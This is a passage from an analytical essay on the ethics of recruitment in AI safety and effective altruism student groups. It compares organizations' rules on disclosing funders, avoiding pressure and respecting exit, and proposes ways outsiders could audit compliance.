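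She does worse under the Charity Commission's standard, because everyone who speaks to the students shares her view and the last session treats a controversial conclusion as settled. She could answer most of this objection by inviting a sceptic in week 6 and making week 7 an optional session for people who want to work in the field.

The email is recruitment, which is acceptable in itself. University tutors send similar messages to promising students every year. But the advertisement didn't prepare Sam for it, so he may wonder whether the seven dinners were auditions, and the Friday deadline gives him little time to think. Maya could fix much of this by adding a line to the advertisement saying that the last week covers careers and that she recommends some participants for research programmes. She could also send the list of programmes to all eight. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*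 gives roughly this kind of notice, since anyone thinking of applying can read there that the course leads on to an alumni community, with news of jobs and fellowships.

### Recruiting openly or keeping careers separate

People who think open recruitment is ordinary can point to law firms, armies and churches, which recruit on campuses without much complaint. 80,000 Hours defines building the field as "recruiting and training skilled people" and creating infrastructure to help them. It argues that this usually only leads people to think more carefully about their careers and understand their options. It also thinks they tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them.

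Some participants want a course that helps them act. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, written by someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, describes how the course moved from understanding the subject to "what one can do, not just what one can say". An adult who applies for a launchpad would reasonably feel let down by a course that stopped at the arguments. It would be patronizing to keep job openings from them to protect their independence.

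One reason to separate courses from career steering is that bad steering can do harm. 80,000 Hours accepts that recruiters sometimes move people into work that is less useful than what they would otherwise have done, or even harmful. From what its staff have seen, it thinks this is much rarer than good outcomes, though it admits that people who don't get involved are hard to survey. Its claim that people notice unsuitable advice is least convincing for beginners. By week 7, for example, nearly everything Sam knows about AI safety has come from Maya, including what he would use to judge her advice.

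Career steering can also make students less willing to object, as it seems to have done at Arthur's workshop, and this could get worse as the field shares more information. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a "consent-first" database through which organizations share information about job applicants and people who have taken part in their programmes. Anyone listed can see their whole profile and opt out at any time, which is much better than notes that a student never sees. But if a facilitator's opinion of a student could reach many of the field's employers, the student might hesitate to tell the facilitator that a reading was nonsense.

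Complete separation would be hard for a small group, where one person may book the room, lead the discussion and know which programmes are hiring. Separating education and recruitment in time is easier. Maya could wait two weeks, as after a retreat, then hold a careers evening with its own sign-up form. She would lose some applications, but the wait would add little to the five to nine months or so that Kairos estimates its most promising participants now take to start having an impact.

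How far a course separates teaching from recruitment should depend on what it promised students. BlueDot tells applicants that it wants people who will act, and those who enrol have accepted that. MIT advertises its careers session, so students know about it in advance and can skip it. The case for a separate careers evening is strongest for courses like Maya's, which invite students to decide whether AI is dangerous. A separate evening lets those who decide that it isn't finish the course with everyone else without signing up for the careers event.

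## Which rules were adopted, and in what form

Maya's funder could refuse to pay her unless she tells students where her salary comes from, or it could publish advice about honesty and let her decide how to follow it. The funder could claim to have a rule in either case, but only the pay condition gives students much protection.

An organization can adopt a rule in four ways. It can publish the rule where a newcomer could read it, teach it to organizers through training sessions or mentors, make it a condition of grants, or enforce it. Enforcing a rule here means naming the people it binds, giving others somewhere to complain, and listing penalties. An organization can take a later step without an earlier one, such as punishing people for breaking a rule it never taught them. It may also publish penalties that it has never applied.

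Going by their public documents, organizations in and around AI safety enforce rules against harassment and danger, but mostly just state or teach rules about persuasion. Several funders don't seem to have published any rules about persuasion.

### What CEA taught, and what it could punish

The fullest advice on persuasion comes from CEA's 2022 training for new EA groups, which McCurdy wrote up. She warned organizers about being pushy and chasing people who drift away, and told them to be honest about how much they know. New leaders are tempted to sound more confident than they are, so she wanted them to admit when they couldn't answer a question and to see themselves as "a fellow explorer" rather than a teacher. She expected the most promising students to ask questions nobody had answered yet, and to trust an organizer who admitted not knowing. Organizers who know nothing put the same students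 off, so she also told them to spend a significant amount of their time learning.

This training covers how organizers describe their beliefs, but not who funds the group. McCurdy also didn't tell organizers to disclose that they hoped to change students' careers, although she advised them to focus on students willing to make such changes. She called the advice "our current best guesses", said it didn't represent CEA's opinions as a whole, and set no penalty for ignoring it.

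CEA attached one condition to its support, a screening for whether organizers understood the arguments. This keeps out some people who would pass on slogans, but it happens before the group opens and doesn't restrict what a well-informed organizer tells students.

Some of the practical material from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is in tension with the training. Its outreach handbook includes guidance on pitches, a pitch workshop for people new to staffing tables, and ready-made text for inviting friends to apply, with a referral form. A student who gets that text from a friend will probably assume the friend wrote it.

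The other guidance from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is mainly about members' welfare. *Launching the EA Groups Resource Centre* (Tan, McCurdy and the CEA Groups Team, 2022) introduced a website of advice for organizers. The site has pages on alcohol, mental health crises and group houses, and one called "Activities to be cautious about", a title that implies caution rather than a ban. Another page gives tips on talking about money, a broader subject than telling newcomers who pays. In April 2026 CEA's community health team published *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture*, which covers codes of conduct, inclusion and gender balance but doesn't mention recruitment methods. The team offered to help with problems but added, "We aren't here to tell you what to do".

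The team has more power than that suggests. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *For Group Organisers* asks organizers to tell the team about anyone whose behaviour is likely to cause harm, and gives harassment, meanness and dishonesty as examples. The team may then talk to the person, or to people who know them, and may add the person to an "ask first" list, which it uses to warn the Centre's teams and other organizations when people who have caused problems apply for a job, a grant or a place at an event. A dishonest organizer could therefore lose funding. But the team doesn't define dishonesty, so it might well act against someone who lied about expenses but not someone whose posters were vague.

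Penalties are clearer at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, where the code of conduct asks for respectful and professional behaviour. EA Global (2026) updated the code to state explicitly that staff might warn or remove people. In June it added a line against fundraising or advocacy for political parties and candidates, because the charities that host the conferences can't legally allow it. This addition limits persuasion on only that one subject.

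### What Open Philanthropy and Kairos ask of organizers

Until 2025, Open Philanthropy funded many organizers of AI safety groups through its University Organizer Fellowship. No known public document shows that it required them to disclose their funding, explain their aims or avoid pressure. Private grant agreements may have included such requirements, but students would have had no way of knowing.

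In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced on 22 July that Kairos would take over this funding and combine it with the mentoring it already ran. Kairos kept the same amounts and largely the same bar for entry. Each group gets $500 to start with, then money for a budget that the organizers draft with a mentor's help. Most groups have no legal entity of their own, so the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, acts as their fiscal sponsor and gives them a card with a spending cap. Kairos said that this would make spending easier to track than payments into organizers' bank accounts, though the card does not record what organizers tell people at the events it pays for.

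Kairos pays stipends only to selected graduate students, so Maya could receive one only if she were a graduate student. Its *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* form is for experienced organizers who want money without mentoring. Applicants report how many graduate organizers will work on the group for at least 15 hours a week, describe their goals, and upload a budget. They can also tick "Marketing and outreach materials" as something they want funded. Kairos doesn't ask what applicants will tell students in those materials, or require the materials to name a funder.

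On the same form, applicants can let Kairos share their details for recruitment, for analysis, for both or for neither, and Kairos promises that their choice won't affect the application. Kairos could require the groups it funds to offer their members the same choice. That would make one of the proposals about contact databases a condition of funding, with almost no extra effort.

Kairos could also have used its latest application round to ask about honesty. According to its *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026), each organizer writes several answers and records spoken replies to two short questions, and Kairos makes most decisions without a further call. In one of the recordings, applicants could describe their group as they would to a stranger at a stall. The form's introduction doesn't mention how organizers should present their groups.

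Kairos may teach some of these norms in private. According to its website, Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* offers workshops on campus outreach and access to a resource centre with dozens of articles. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) hosted an early version of that centre, which had only three headings, covering the basics, strategy and logistics. This version had no counterpart to the community health section that CEA gives EA groups, though CEA described the early version as unfinished.

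Among these funders, only the Future of Life Institute has a published honesty condition, the disclosure rule for its creator grants.

### A ban on manipulation that binds the students

BlueDot Impact comes closest to a written ban on manipulation. Its *Policies*, published on its AI Safety Fundamentals course site, require everyone who takes part in a course to agree to a code of conduct that includes the line "Don't mislead or manipulate." Participants must also be willing to change their minds, and share their uncertainty and the true reasons for their beliefs as much as they can.

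BlueDot addresses its code to participants. The code doesn't clearly bind the facilitators or the staff who write the advertisements, who could manipulate a newcomer much more easily than another newcomer could. BlueDot threatens warnings or bans for unnecessary rudeness, and the violations it lists are harassment, threats, bigotry and malice, not manipulation. It is more definite about attendance. Participants who skip discussions can get a formal written warning and, in very rare cases, lose their place. Participants can still leave freely under this rule, because they lose only the course.

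BlueDot's data policy restricts what BlueDot itself can do. Employers and community organizers ask BlueDot who is taking the course. It promises to share application data with them only if the participant agrees, to take no money for it, and to leave out sensitive information. It also promises that recipients will use the data only in an applicant's favour. BlueDot can hardly check this, and when two people compete for one job, using the data to help one of them hurts the other.

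Local groups that reuse BlueDot's courses face looser rules. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) lets them use the material freely if they credit BlueDot and make clear who is running the course. They may not advertise "the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course" or issue certificates for it. These rules guard against misleading students and protect BlueDot's name, but they don't require groups to disclose their own funding and aims. BlueDot also asks groups to report any "standout participants you think we should know about", but doesn't tell them to get permission first, so an organizer could submit a participant's name without the participant ever knowing.

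BlueDot Impact is open about recruitment, even without a rule that requires it. On its *Technical AI Safety* course page, it tells applicants that it "runs a talent pipeline, not just a course" and scouts for promising participants while the course is running, so anyone who reads the page knows that the discussions are partly used to assess them. It is less open about money. BlueDot says in a summary on its website that it has raised $35 million, but doesn't name a donor. Good Ventures records a grant of $25,649,888 over three years, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. If the $35 million includes that grant, it makes up nearly three quarters of the total.

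Smaller course providers also have codes. The Cape Institute for Safe AI (CISAI), a South African nonprofit, runs courses, fellowships and hackathons, and supports a volunteer network called AI Safety South Africa. CISAI's *Code of Conduct* (2026) applies to participants in both organizations' activities and lists curiosity and compassion among its values. Under AI Safety South Africa's *Code of Conduct*, members may not use the group's channels to pursue romance or persist after someone declines, and people in positions of influence must take particular care. The restriction covers only romantic and sexual advances, though the same reasoning would apply to an organizer who keeps inviting a first-year student to dinner to interest them in AI safety.

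### PauseAI's codes

PauseAI has the most developed enforcement of any of these groups. Its *Code of Conduct* covers its events, online platforms and forums, and bans harassment, threats, ridicule and illegal drugs. The designated safeguarding contact can separate the people involved or suspend someone while investigating a complaint. The penalties are the same as those in the safeguarding protocol. PauseAI forbids retaliation against anyone who complains in good faith, and in its *Sexual Harassment Policy* it promises to follow up within three working days.

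Hardly any of PauseAI's code concerns how the group wins people over. The only persuasion it explicitly bans is persuading people to use alcohol, cannabis or illegal drugs. Two other provisions could help someone who feels pressured to join. PauseAI encourages members to "honor a no", and it doesn't tolerate continuing a behaviour after being asked to stop. PauseAI could punish a volunteer under the second rule for messaging a student after he objected, but these provisions give less help to a student who finds it hard to object.

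In PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, people at its protests pledge nonviolence, respect and obedience to the law, but not accuracy. They also promise to avoid statements that may undermine the movement's message or reputation. PauseAI has good reasons to want discipline in front of cameras, particularly after the attack on Altman's home, but a protester who thinks a banner exaggerates might break the pledge by saying so when a reporter asks.

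PauseAI does ask for accuracy elsewhere. In its *Communication Strategy*, it warns that it "cannot afford to lose credibility by spreading false information", then lists narratives to push, including that AI models are "digital brains" that nobody can properly control. Because the only reason it gives for accuracy is its own credibility, members have no grounds for correcting an exaggeration that the public likes. On a page about its culture, PauseAI also asks members to be open to criticism and to the possibility of being wrong about how to prevent AI risks, which invites doubts about tactics more than about the danger itself.

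PauseAI US is a separate entity with its own leadership, so these documents don't necessarily bind it.

### The five rules compared

The table shows the highest level each organization has reached on each rule and notes limits where they matter. "None found" means that no public document is known to contain such a rule. Contracts and private training may contain more rules.

| Organization | Who pays | Beliefs and aims | Pressure | Declining and leaving | Judging for oneself |
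|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | None found | Taught, for beliefs; people can report dishonesty | Taught | Taught | Condition of support, for organizers' own understanding |
| Open Philanthropy's organizer funding | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Kairos's Pathfinder | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Future of Life Institute's creator grants | Condition of money | None found | None found | None found | None found |
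| BlueDot Impact | None found | Stated, for participants | Stated, for participants | Stated, for sharing data | Stated, for participants |
| PauseAI | None found | Stated, against false information | Enforced once someone objects | Enforced once someone objects | Stated, mainly for tactics |
| CISAI and AI Safety South Africa | None found | None found | Enforced, for romantic advances | Enforced, for romantic advances | Stated, as curiosity |

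Of the five rules, funder disclosure has the fewest adopters, although it is the easiest to write down. Kairos could add it to Pathfinder's terms in one sentence.

It makes sense for an organization to enforce rules on harassment first, because harassment does more harm than a vague poster. Those rules are also easier to enforce, since someone who has been harassed usually knows it and can name the person responsible, while a student who has been misled may never find out. Organizations can also borrow the wording. BlueDot based its code heavily on that of the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers that has no need to persuade people its subject is important.

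Organizations also have a less respectable reason to prefer codes about harassment. These codes mostly restrain individual members, and a group can expel an offender and carry on as before. A code against misleading recruits would restrain the group's own leaders and might reduce recruitment every term.

### What changed after the criticism

Several practices have changed since *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* appeared in 2022 and the Columbia organizer resigned in 2023. The organizations gave mostly practical reasons for the changes.

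CEA's training is the partial exception. McCurdy hoped it would improve the quality, epistemics and impact of new groups. She argued that honesty attracts better people, and mentioned virtue only in passing. She credited the advice to CEA's experience mentoring groups and to other people's material, so it can't simply count as a reply to Hawking. CEA then rewrote its resource centre in October 2023, a few months after the Columbia post, because organizers found the old site overwhelming. Robinson, McCurdy and colleagues (2023), in *Launching the new EA Groups Resource Centre*, explained that over forty user interviews had led to a clearer, shorter site with fewer links to follow.

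Organizer pay has become more restricted, at least on paper. In about 2022, CEA's accelerator offered stipends to people starting groups, whereas Pathfinder limits them to selected graduate students. The programmes serve different kinds of group, so the comparison doesn't prove that any one funder changed its mind. Still, a student who assumes that an undergraduate organizer is unpaid is now more likely to be right. Kairos justified the 2025 transfer by citing the flexibility of a smaller organization, a single application process and simpler taxes, and didn't present the stipend limit as a matter of honesty.

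AI safety groups separate from effective altruism (EA) groups may have done the most for candour. A student who signs up at a stall marked "AI safety" knows more about what he is joining than one who signs up to do good effectively and hears about AI in the fifth week. But *AI safety university groups* made the early case for separate groups on the grounds that the work was neglected. Its author knew of only 16 groups doing it, against more than 80 EA groups. The organizer who compared the two kinds of group in 2023 also gave mainly practical reasons for having separate ones. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, want more of them because they are "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent".

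Critics may have had more influence than these announcements suggest. Organizations seldom credit the people who embarrassed them, and a funder worried about paying undergraduates to recruit their friends might prefer to cite tax reasons. The stated reasons still matter because they affect how easily a funder can reverse its decision. A funder that stopped paying undergraduates because it was inconvenient can resume once the inconvenience is gone. If Kairos had adopted the limit so that newcomers could trust a friendly invitation, it would have to explain what had changed before dropping it.

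### Who was available to oversee the groups

In about 2022, when CEA's accelerator was new, a CEA staff member replied online to a former organizer who had described bad experiences. Writing in a personal capacity, the staff member said that the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff covered around 100 university groups, and that CEA couldn't keep completely up to date on each one. With a 40-hour week spent only on this work, that is about 36 minutes per group each week. CEA was hiring, and expected the accelerator to add "a lot more oversight and support". In the meantime, CEA encouraged groups to write publicly about how they were doing, which depends on organizers reporting their own mistakes.

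Kairos provides more regular contact. Under the 2025 terms in its *Apply as a Mentor*, mentors agree to three weekly hour-long calls with an organizer, then monthly or bimonthly calls, and roughly monthly half-hour check-ins with Kairos staff. They get $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. That is enough time for a mentor to notice that an organizer has begun to talk about students as targets. But Kairos asks mentors to be "encouraging, supportive, and warm", and doesn't list checking a group's posters or talking to its members among their duties, so a mentor mostly hears what the organizer chooses to mention.

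## How compliance could be judged

To judge whether Maya's group keeps the five rules, someone who doesn't rely on her word would need signs that an outsider could check. They should also expect a group under inspection to try to look good.

### Signs an outsider could check

Funder disclosure is the easiest rule to check, because anybody can open the sign-up page and look for a funder's name. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising, has run a similar check on a large scale. *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) covered 509 accounts on Instagram and TikTok. The ASA judged 769 posts by randomly chosen influencers to be likely advertisements, and 438 of them (57%) were adequately labelled. About a fifth of the posts that failed had a label the ASA doesn't accept, such as "gifted" or "brand ambassador".

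A student group could fake disclosure in much the same way, by thanking "our partners" or naming only an obscure intermediary. It could also add the funder's name a week before an inspection, so a judge should check archived copies of the page and listen to what Maya says at the stall.

The judge could compare the group's advertisement with its syllabus to see whether it is open about its aims. A poster offering an introduction to machine learning doesn't match a course that spends five weeks on human extinction. The group could hide the mismatch by keeping both documents vague or by teaching a different syllabus from the one it publishes. The judge should therefore ask a student for the readings and the funder for the grant application, which should state the same aims as the poster. Maya's beliefs are harder to check. The judge could ask her privately how likely she thinks a catastrophe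 is, then ask several members what they think she would say. A large gap would suggest that she has been softening or exaggerating her view, but the test would miss this if she gave the judge the same figure she gives members.

The measures a group reports to its funder show how much reason it has to pressure people, though no document records the pressure itself. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. It concludes that the more highly engaged members an organizer produces, the more closely senior people should look at how the organizer did it. A judge could therefore visit the groups with the most such members first, although some of these groups will turn out to be excellent. A group can disguise its incentives by adding a score for "understanding" to its report when everyone knows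 that renewal depends on job placements. The funder's reasons for its last few renewals and refusals would therefore be more informative than the report.

To assess respect for exit, the judge could count the messages a student gets after saying no. There should be none. Organizers can keep the official count at zero by writing from their own phones, asking a friend to speak to the student, or recording "no" as "busy this term", so it is safer to count what the student receives. A tester could sign up, decline an invitation, and keep everything that arrives over the next two months, though this wouldn't show how the group treats people who have already made friends there.

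If a group helps people judge for themselves, its participants should be able to state the strongest objection to the group's views. The judge could ask some participants individually to do this and have a well-informed sceptic mark the answers without seeing the names. A facilitator could coach participants by teaching them one stock objection and its rebuttal, but asking how a critic would answer the rebuttal would expose most of this coaching. The judge should also test participants before the course, because some will already be good at arguing.

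### People who don't answer

A judge can use a survey to learn what the documents leave out, such as whether students felt pressured. But the people a group put off are the least likely to reply. Hawking pointed out that someone who leaves owes the organizers nothing and may give a vague answer to be left alone. The survey also won't reach people who heard the group was a cult and never came, because they aren't on any list.

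Suppose 40 students start Maya's course, 24 finish and 16 leave. At the end she sends everyone a survey asking whether they felt pressured to agree or to join anything.

| | Started | Answered | Reported pressure | Felt pressed but didn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers | 24 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Leavers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 1 | 6 |

Maya sees one report of pressure in 22 answers (about 4.5%). The true share is 7 in 40 (17.5%), almost four times as high. Only 12.5% of the leavers responded, compared with 83% of the finishers, and her respectable overall response rate of 55% hides that difference.

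She can't see the last column, and 18 people didn't answer, so as far as she knows the true share could be anything from 1 in 40 (2.5%), if none of them felt pressed, to 19 in 40 (47.5%), if all of them did. More answers from finishers would hardly narrow this range, because only four of them didn't answer. If she picked 7 of the 14 leavers who didn't answer at random and got them all to reply, she could expect about three to report pressure, and she would know that something was wrong.

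A small sample can miss a problem even when everyone answers. Suppose a funder draws 20 people at random from a large programme, all 20 reply honestly, and none reports pressure. If the true rate were 14%, the chance of this result would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. To lower that limit to 5%, the funder would need 59 answers with no reports of pressure, which is more than many groups could collect in a year. It could pool answers from several groups, but might then miss one bad group among good ones.

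### How much complaints miss

Counting complaints is cheaper than running a survey, but it can miss nearly all misconduct. Some of the clearest figures on underreporting come from Australia, where a state parliament investigated groups that recruit students under false pretences and then control their money, friendships and sleep. No AI safety group is known to do anything comparable, so the figures are relevant here only as evidence about reporting.

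An official from RMIT University, which has almost 100,000 students, told the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the Recruitment Methods and Impacts of Cults* (2025) that the university had received five formal complaints about cult recruitment between 2023 and 2025. Around 32 students had raised it with the university's counsellors over seven years, and as far as the official knew, no student had given it as a reason on a withdrawal form. The Australian Catholic University had also received fewer than ten reports in a couple of years, but when staff informally asked students to raise their hands if it had happened to them, around 50 did. Many of the 50 may have had only a brief conversation that they saw no reason to report. Still, anyone relying on complaints alone would have concluded that almost nothing was happening.

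At another hearing of the Parliament of Victoria inquiry, the University of Melbourne's chaplaincy coordinator suggested why students stay silent. They may not realize who approached them, or may forget, and some feel ashamed or distrust officials. The student union had tried a survey but found it hard to word. When it asked students whether a cult had ever approached them, many weren't sure whether they had met a cult or just "some very persuasive group". Students would have the same trouble if asked whether an AI safety group had manipulated them. They can more easily say whether somebody messaged them after they had said no, or whether they knew who paid the organizer.

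The number of complaints recorded can depend heavily on who receives them, as charity fundraising in Britain shows. UK Fundraising's *Regulator data shows ‘marked increase’ in complaints about door-to-door fundraising* reports that the Fundraising Regulator, an independent body that oversees charities' appeals to the public, received 60 complaints about door-to-door fundraising in 2022–23. A sample of 57 large charities received 4,056 such complaints that year, nearly 70 times as many, according to the charity news site Civil Society.

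Even charities hear from only some of the people who mind their fundraising. The Fundraising Regulator's *The public's experience and expectations of charitable fundraising* (2026) reports a polling company's survey of 3,018 British adults. About 13% remembered door-to-door fundraising from the past year, and 51% of those, or roughly 200 people, rated the experience negatively. The regulator received only 387 complaints within its remit, about every kind of fundraising, in the year to August 2025. Nearly half of those surveyed had never heard of the regulator. A bad experience doesn't mean that a fundraiser broke a rule, since many people dislike any stranger at the door.

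The survey found these people because it sampled the whole public, including those who had shut the door. A university could do the same by asking a random sample of all its students about their contact with student societies. An open invitation to people with a grievance would instead over-represent bad experiences. The Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high‑control groups* summarizes an anonymous questionnaire in which 10.7% of respondents said a group had made contact at school, university or work. Such answers help show how these groups find people, but not what proportion of students they approach or harm.

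### Rewarding people who left

Hawking suggested giving people who left pizza in exchange for feedback. Hawking wanted to hear from everyone, including people who had never seemed like promising recruits, because a message that puts one person off may put off others.

A small payment would work better than pizza with Maya, which some leavers would see as another invitation. Paying the 14 silent leavers in the example $15 each would cost $210, less than half of the $500 Kairos gives each group to start with. Someone outside the group should ask the questions, and everyone should get the same amount whatever they answer. Payment also brings in people with no strong feelings, who would otherwise ignore the request.

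The request itself could break the rule about leaving people alone. Maya can avoid this by asking students at sign-up whether an outside reviewer may send them one message if they drop out. Those who say no will still be missing from the results, but the group will know how many there are.

She could also cheat by deciding who counts as a leaver. If a student walks out angrily after the first session, she could easily claim that the student "never really started". The reviewer should therefore get the list of participants on the first day and use it to count who left.

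Leavers also need to trust the reviewer with their details. When the Victorian committee released its final report in July 2026, it accidentally leaked hundreds of personal email addresses, according to The Daily Aus' *Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors*. Some belonged to people who had left the groups the committee was investigating. A reviewer of student groups could delete each address once the payment has gone through. Maya should see only a summary covering several courses, since in a group of 16 leavers she might recognize who wrote a particular sentence.

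Hawking also warned that people find it harder to criticize organizers than organizers think, and advised organizers to reward criticism in front of other potential critics. Maya could begin each term by describing a complaint from the previous term and what she changed in response.

### Who should do the judging

Each possible judge would see different things and have different reasons to look away.

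| Judge | Access | Incentives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself | Messages, records and the names of everyone who left | Wants to find nothing wrong | A few hours of an organizer's time |
| Its funder | Budgets, reports and anything else it makes a condition of the grant | Wants recruits, and wants its own choices to look good | Staff time for every group |
| The university | Stalls, rooms and student complaints | Wants to avoid scandal, and may ignore anything milder | Low if an existing office does it |
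| A journalist | Public posts, leaked documents and people willing to talk | Wants a striking story | Weeks of work on a single case |
| An independent review body | Whatever funders require groups to hand over | Depends on who pays it | Salaries, visits and payments to leavers |

Groups that judge themselves tend to leave things out, even when the law requires them to be included. British charities with incomes above £1 million must publish a statement on their fundraising that includes the number of complaints they received. Of 202 annual reports checked, 56% met the requirements in full, up from 33% in 2022 (Civil Society, *Most charities now fully comply with rules on fundraising reporting, regulator finds*, 2026).

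Charities can also report their own breaches to the regulator. The Fundraising Regulator's *Casework Insights and Trends* records 19 such reports in 2024–25, none of which led to a formal investigation. Seven were about face-to-face fundraising but covered only four incidents, because in three of them both the charity and the agency it had hired reported the breach. Organizations may be more willing to report themselves when someone else knows about the breach.

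A funder has more power than any other judge because it can withdraw the money, but it may not want to look closely. The Fundraising Regulator (2018) investigated Neet Feet, an agency that had pressed householders to donate to its client charities. Seven of the eight charities had failed to make all reasonable efforts to check that the agency was following the rules. Most had paid too little attention to its training materials and doorstep work, and had sent too few people to pose as householders or shadow its fundraisers. The charities wanted the donors Neet Feet signed up, much as a funder of AI safety groups wants the researchers those groups produce.

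Some universities already have suitable rules, but apply them to religious groups. The University of Chicago (2023) asks religious advisers and student leaders to follow a framework under which students join or leave "without pressure or coercion of any kind". Groups must take people off mailing lists on request and state their religious purpose on all publicity. The university can revoke an adviser's status at any time.

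The University of Southern California (USC) goes further on sponsors in its *Ethical Framework of Conduct*, which requires a religious group's name or subtitle to identify any off-campus sponsor, in letters large enough to read easily on a flyer or free gift. Under an equivalent rule, Maya's stall might have to say "AI Safety Society – funded by Kairos". A committee reviews possible violations and can send a letter of reprimand, and the dean can withdraw recognition from the group. Neither code requires the university to publish how many complaints it receives or how it settles them, so students can't tell whether anyone enforces the rules. USC also tells religious directors to treat disagreements with the administration as an internal matter. A university with similar power to discipline AI safety groups might use it against one that had merely annoyed a department with close ties to an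 AI company.

Journalists don't need anyone's permission to check compliance, and the investigation of pro-industry influencers on X showed how much an outsider can work out from public links. But journalists usually start from a tip, and tips lead to worse offenders. The ASA found that influencers who had drawn complaints labelled their advertisements less reliably than those it had picked at random. Judging the whole field by cases that began with a tip would therefore make it look worse than it is.

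### An independent review body

In a single sentence, Hawking proposed an independent "Red Team" organization that would look for faults in the strategies of bodies such as CEA and Open Philanthropy and in the activities of individual student groups. Hawking didn't say who would pay for the organization or what it could do to a group that ignored it.

British street fundraising offers a working model. Civil Society's *Chuggers break more rules in the summer* reports that the industry's self-regulator made 1,283 checks on street teams in the year to August 2013. In some, hired mystery shoppers posed as members of the public. The teams received an average of 46 penalty points per check. According to the Institute of Fundraising's *Mystery Shopping Programme Terms of Reference* (2019), mystery shoppers only record what happened, and a separate office decides whether a fundraiser broke a rule.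 This division would suit AI safety groups, because a student volunteer can write down what an organizer said without deciding what counts as manipulation.

Civil Society reports that between 2016–17 and 2017–18, the share of visits to fundraisers that led to penalties fell from 19% to 16% on streets, and from 44% to 28% on private sites such as shopping centres. Fundraisers may have behaved better, or become better at spotting the visitors. The fundraisers' own membership organization published the figures, and it had reason to welcome a fall.

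The penalties were mild. According to UK Fundraising's *Street fundraising breaches continue to fall says IoF* (2017), each point was worth £1, but an organization paid nothing until it had collected 1,000 points in a year. At the earlier average of 46 points per visit, that would take about 22 visits. The fines funded training.

Visiting AI safety groups would take fairly little time. Two visits a year to the group at each of the 37 leading US universities known to have one, at three hours per visit including the write-up, would take 222 hours, or less than six weeks of one person's time. Sending people to pose as newcomers would be an awkward way to enforce honesty. The review body could reduce the problem by telling every group that it will have two unannounced visits during the year, and by keeping visitors away from retreats and personal conversations, where members might confide in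 them without knowing who they are.

Funding is the harder problem, since the donors who pay for AI safety groups would probably pay for the review body too. The Fundraising Regulator asks charities for a levy, but its check of annual reports included 34 that had refused to pay or had ignored the invoices. Funders of AI safety groups could instead commit several years of the review body's budget in advance, so that a harsh report wouldn't threaten the next year's salaries. They would also have to let it publish findings about their own grants.

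Organizers would need a way to appeal, because a published finding of manipulation could come up in a 20-year-old's job interviews. The Fundraising Regulator lets both complainants and the organizations they complain about ask for an outside review of its decisions. It received three requests in 2024–25. None led to a changed finding, though in one case the reviewer recommended clearer wording.

The best evidence that outside checks change behaviour comes from advertising. In 2021, the ASA reported that 122 Instagram accounts it had examined properly disclosed 35% of their advertisements. By 2024 they disclosed 49%. The ASA partly credits its own monitoring, but cautions that it changed its method between the two checks. Its next check, the *Travel Influencer Disclosure Snapshot Report*, found that disclosure in travel posts from November 2025 was still inconsistent and often inadequate.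 The ASA could name these influencers publicly and buy advertisements warning their likely followers about them. A review body for student groups would have no similar power unless funders agreed to act on its findings.
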